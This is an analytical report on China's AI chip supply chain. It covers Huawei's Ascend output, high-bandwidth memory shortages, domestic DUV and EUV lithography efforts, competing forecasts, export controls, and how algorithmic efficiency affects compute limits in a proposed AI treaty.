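Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, puts two processor dies in each of these chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950 to improve the yield. The newer N+3 process may well have more defects than the table assumes. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that yields would be too low for data-centre chips, based on a phone processor made with N+3. But Epoch AI lists N+3 as the process for the Ascend 950, so either the yields are better than TechInsights expected or Huawei is accepting heavy losses.

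SMIC could make enough processor dies even if most of them were defective. SemiAnalysis estimates that the company could process 45,000 wafers a month with its advanced processes at the end of 2025, and forecasts 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Each wafer holds about 143 dies the size of the Ascend 950's. If three-quarters of them failed, 20,000 wafers a month would still supply enough dies for more than 4 million chips a year.

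### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make only 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The main constraint is memory. The United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will draw on several sources:

| Chip | Number | Likely source of memory |
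|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips would depend on foreign HBM. The figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. The leading memory maker, CXMT, had sent samples of a recent type of HBM to chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. Only about 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's stacks worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix.

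The shortage has also raised prices. Reuters' sources, cited in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), say the prices of Chinese AI chips rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months. But the technical gap may close fairly soon. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum, puts China one product generation behind in HBM, and CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package the memory.

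A treaty that identified AI chips by standard high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could miss half of Huawei's production, because the Ascend 950PR may not use it. Huawei describes the chip's memory as a type of HBM, but Epoch AI infers from the chip's layout that the memory is closer to the ordinary low-power kind.

Huawei's 2026 output amounts to about 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. That is a poor result for a company trying to replace Nvidia, but a treaty would still need to cover it, because it is about half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 and enough for 55,000 clusters at the 16-H100 limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a single data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei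 speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

### China's own DUV machines

SMIC still makes its advanced chips on DUV machines from ASML, so ASML's sales and service records give outsiders some idea of what SMIC can produce. But China is starting to make replacements. In July 2026 a source said that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion DUV machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns (The Standard, *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*).

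Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with roughly 130 a year from ASML. Delays at Japanese parts suppliers limited the first year's output. SMIC and two other Chinese companies were to test the machines on production lines before using them for volume output. Nobody has published figures for the machines' speed or accuracy.

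China's older lithography company, SMEE, makes simpler machines that don't use a water film. They can print the coarser layers of a chip, and SMEE claims they have processed more than 10 million wafers (*Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин*, 2026).

Twenty immersion machines would hardly affect the world market, but one might be enough for a small secret fab. Running continuously at 100 wafers an hour, less than a third of the speed of ASML's best immersion machine, it could make about 73,000 exposures a month, enough to expose 1,000 wafers 73 times each. A register based on ASML's records could therefore start to miss AI chip production before China has a working EUV machine.

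### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

A secret Chinese prototype could eventually remove the need for ASML. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) describes a machine that nearly fills a factory floor. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

The team used parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Some of the parts came through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. Salvaged parts can be enough for one prototype, but a production line needs a steady supply.

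The light source is one of the main obstacles. In ASML's machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The source must be powerful, because a weak one takes longer to expose each wafer, and it must run for long periods without tin contaminating the mirrors. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts.

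In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex displayed an EUV light source that it said produced more than 15 watts, but did not switch it on. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reports a comparison with the 250-watt sources that ASML introduced in 2018 and 2019. If output fell in proportion to power, a machine that exposed 150 wafers an hour at 250 watts would expose nine an hour at 15 watts. The real figure could be lower, because Langdao seems to have measured the light at the plasma, before some of it was lost on the way to the rest of the machine.

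A commercial fab could not make money at that speed, but a government might not need a profit. A small secret fab could finish 1,000 wafers a month, each with 15 EUV exposures, using three such machines running continuously.

The mirrors are also hard to copy. Glass and even air absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a near vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A good EUV mirror reflects about 70 per cent of the light. After ten reflections, 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 per cent, is left. If each mirror reflected 65 per cent, only 1.3 per cent would be left, and the machine would need a light source about twice as powerful to work at the same speed. The German company Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, and each one takes months. Reuters' sources said the Chinese machine was behind mainly because it lacked comparable optics.

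A complete EUV lithography machine has more than 100,000 components, and it also needs suitable masks and light-sensitive coatings. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but commercial chips made with the technology did not appear until 2019. Canon and Nikon, both experienced makers of lithography machines, tried to develop EUV and gave up. China has the advantage of knowing that EUV works, and it employs people who helped to build the technology. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China would eventually succeed.

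As of August 2026, when Tom's Hardware reviewed the programme, no one had reported exposing a wafer on the prototype. No primary source had confirmed claims in Chinese media that Huawei would begin EUV trial production in 2025 and mass production in 2026. In October, Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports that another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November to improve its own prototype light source. EUVIC's founder says the source can already help inspect chips and develop coatings, but these uses are far short of a machine that prints chips.

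Electron-beam machines, like EUV machines, can print very fine patterns, and China has announced one called Xizhi. But CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes EUV as the only technology precise and fast enough for advanced production.

### Who forecasts what

Most people who forecast China's progress have a stake in the answer. ASML wants to reassure its investors while keeping its Chinese customers. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that the chance of a major Chinese competitor was "still pretty low", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*. The head of Zeiss, whose estimate Rahmoune (2026) reports in *Machine EUV*, has a similar stake. Xiang Ligang, who leads a Chinese industry alliance, was more optimistic about China's progress in Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*.

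The forecasts of chip output come from a different group. Chris McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, and argues for keeping export controls. His forecast, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, dates from December 2025. Forkast reports a forecast by Bernstein, which advises investors.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest | Main assumption |
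|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, via Reuters | Chips from the prototype by 2028 | Wants fast progress | Engineers solve the optics in time |
| People close to the project, via Reuters | 2030 | Unclear, since they are unnamed | The same, with delays |
| Fouquet, ASML | China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips | Sells machines to China | China remains without EUV machines |
| Head of Zeiss | EUV gap of about 15 years | Supplies ASML | Progress in DUV does not close the EUV gap |
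| Ahn Jin-ho, Hanyang University | Volume EUV machine unlikely within ten years | EUV specialist in a competing country | Know-how takes decades to build up |
| Xiang | Chinese lithography more competitive in 2028–2030 | Represents Chinese industry | Domestic development keeps accelerating |
| Epoch AI | Advanced Chinese lithography probably after 2030 | Research group with no chips to sell | Controls on machines remain |
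| McGuire | Huawei at 2% of Nvidia's computing output in 2027, at most | Supports export controls | SMIC stays at 7 nanometres and Nvidia grows 50% a year |
| Bernstein, via Forkast | Chinese AI chip capacity above home demand by 2028 | Sells research to investors | Supply grows faster than demand |

The lithography forecasts may disagree less than they seem to, because Fouquet's 10 to 15 years could describe how far China trails ASML rather than how much longer it needs. ASML's technology produced its first commercial chips in 2019, so a country 10 to 15 years behind would reach the same point between 2029 and 2034. The early end of that range is close to the 2030 estimate from people inside the Chinese project. If Fouquet meant 10 to 15 years from now, the date would be 2036 to 2041. Several years could also separate the first chips from volume production.

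Bernstein and McGuire also measure different things. Chinese suppliers can meet most of China's demand while making a small share of the world's computing power. The research firm TrendForce raised its forecast of Chinese suppliers' share of their home market in 2026 from about 50 to nearly 90 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Nvidia's official sales in China had stopped in the first half of the year, which would have raised that share even if Chinese companies had made no more chips. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to have 86 per cent of their home market in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

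McGuire's median forecast was that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025, and his deliberately aggressive forecast was 800,000. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000, though many of those chips used foreign dies and memory. Even so, Huawei's share of computing power has stayed about as low as McGuire predicted, because Nvidia's output grew so much.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia in chip performance until at least 2030. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. These forecasts support the view that production for the world market will stay concentrated this decade, but they do not justify a treaty that leaves Chinese fabs uninspected during that time.

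### Do export controls create new producers?

Fouquet has warned that trying to strangle China could create a competitor. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the same argument in October 2026 against the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would stop companies from selling immersion DUV machines to China and servicing those already there. ASML would lose business under the bill, since it expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, but the argument could still be right.

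China's push for self-sufficiency in chips began before the US controls. Its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015, while the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and extended controls to the wider chip industry in 2022, according to Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* The Chinese toolmaker SMEE has been working on lithography since 2002. If China was going to seek self-sufficiency anyway, lifting the controls would mainly give it better chips and machines in the meantime.

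But SMEE's slow progress suggests that ambition alone was not enough. For most of SMEE's history, Chinese fabs could buy better machines from ASML, so they had little reason to spend production time testing SMEE's. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers who could no longer buy the best foreign equipment. Domestic suppliers' share of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases rose from about 10 to 35 per cent in the three years to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. CSIS reports that China's third state chip fund prioritised manufacturing equipment after the controls tightened. The recruitment drive behind the EUV project began in 2019, the year after Washington started pressing the Dutch government to block EUV sales.

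This timing fits the claim that controls speed up rivals' progress, but does not prove it. Chinese spending on chips was rising anyway, and nobody can observe how quickly the toolmakers would have improved without the controls. Reuters' sources also said the controls had slowed China's progress for years and constrained Huawei's output of advanced chips.

Export controls most likely make China's chip supply chain smaller now and more independent later. That would complicate a treaty negotiated in the 2030s, because inspectors would need access to Chinese machine makers as well as fabs. China's EUV project has already used false names to hide its staff's identities, so other countries might find even a complete declaration hard to believe.

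One drawback of selling China more chips is the computing power it would gain. McGuire estimates that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. Inspectors could at least compare records from those chips' supply chain. But such sales probably would not end China's programme to make its own chips. One of Reuters' sources said China wanted the United States "100% kicked out" of its supply chains.

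### When the same result needs fewer chips

Concentration can also matter less without any new producer, as AI developers learn to get the same result from fewer chips. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and Thiergart cite, a task that takes 10,000 chips today needs:

*10,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 370 chips after three years*

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent range of five to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

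| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips needed after three years, starting from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | about 1,680 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.8-fold | about 440 |
| Estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart | threefold | about 370 |
| Amodei | fourfold | about 160 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | about 70 |

The slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of about 25 after three years, so treaty limits fixed for a decade would be based on a guess. The average may also overstate the gains for small clusters. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the past improvement depended on using a lot of computing, and that small models gained far less. If that continues, someone with a few hundred hidden chips would benefit less than the table suggests.

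If the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, the number of chips needed to reach it falls whatever the leading companies do. The common reply that the most capable systems keep using more computing applies only to keeping up with those systems. McGuire puts the growth of the largest training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a run that used 10,000 chips would be followed three years later by one that used the equivalent of about 740,000, and only companies with access to the main producers could keep up.

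The reply is also weaker under a treaty that stops the largest runs from growing. The leaders would stop advancing, and the computing needed to match them would keep falling unless the treaty also slowed research into better methods.

China's small chip supply chain becomes more important as the computing power needed for the same AI results falls. If efficiency triples each year, Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents from 2026 could do as much in 2029 as nearly 24 million could in 2026. That is slightly more than Nvidia's entire output for 2026.

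### Signs that the concentration is ending

The clearest sign would be volume production on EUV machines that ASML did not make. The first exposed wafer from Shenzhen would come well before that, but China might not announce it. Analysts could take apart Huawei's chips and examine the printed patterns for signs that one EUV exposure had replaced several DUV ones. High transistor density alone would not be enough evidence, because stacking layers of circuits also raises density. Huawei has begun using this technique, which it calls LogicFolding, in its phone processors and plans to use it in AI chips from 2030.

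Other changes could become visible sooner:

- SMIC or another Chinese fab uses Aishengna's immersion machines for production, and deliveries approach the 20 planned for 2027.
- Teardowns find Chinese HBM in large numbers of Ascend chips, or CXMT's yields approach those of SK Hynix.
- A major designer moves a large share of its AI chips from TSMC to Samsung, Intel or Rapidus.
- Huawei exports AI chips in quantity. It has been exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times.
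- A developer matches a recent leading model with a few hundred chips, and others repeat the result.

EUV light sources shown at trade fairs are much weaker evidence. Langdao's light source needs another three to five years before mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A buyer would still need the mirrors and the rest of the machine.
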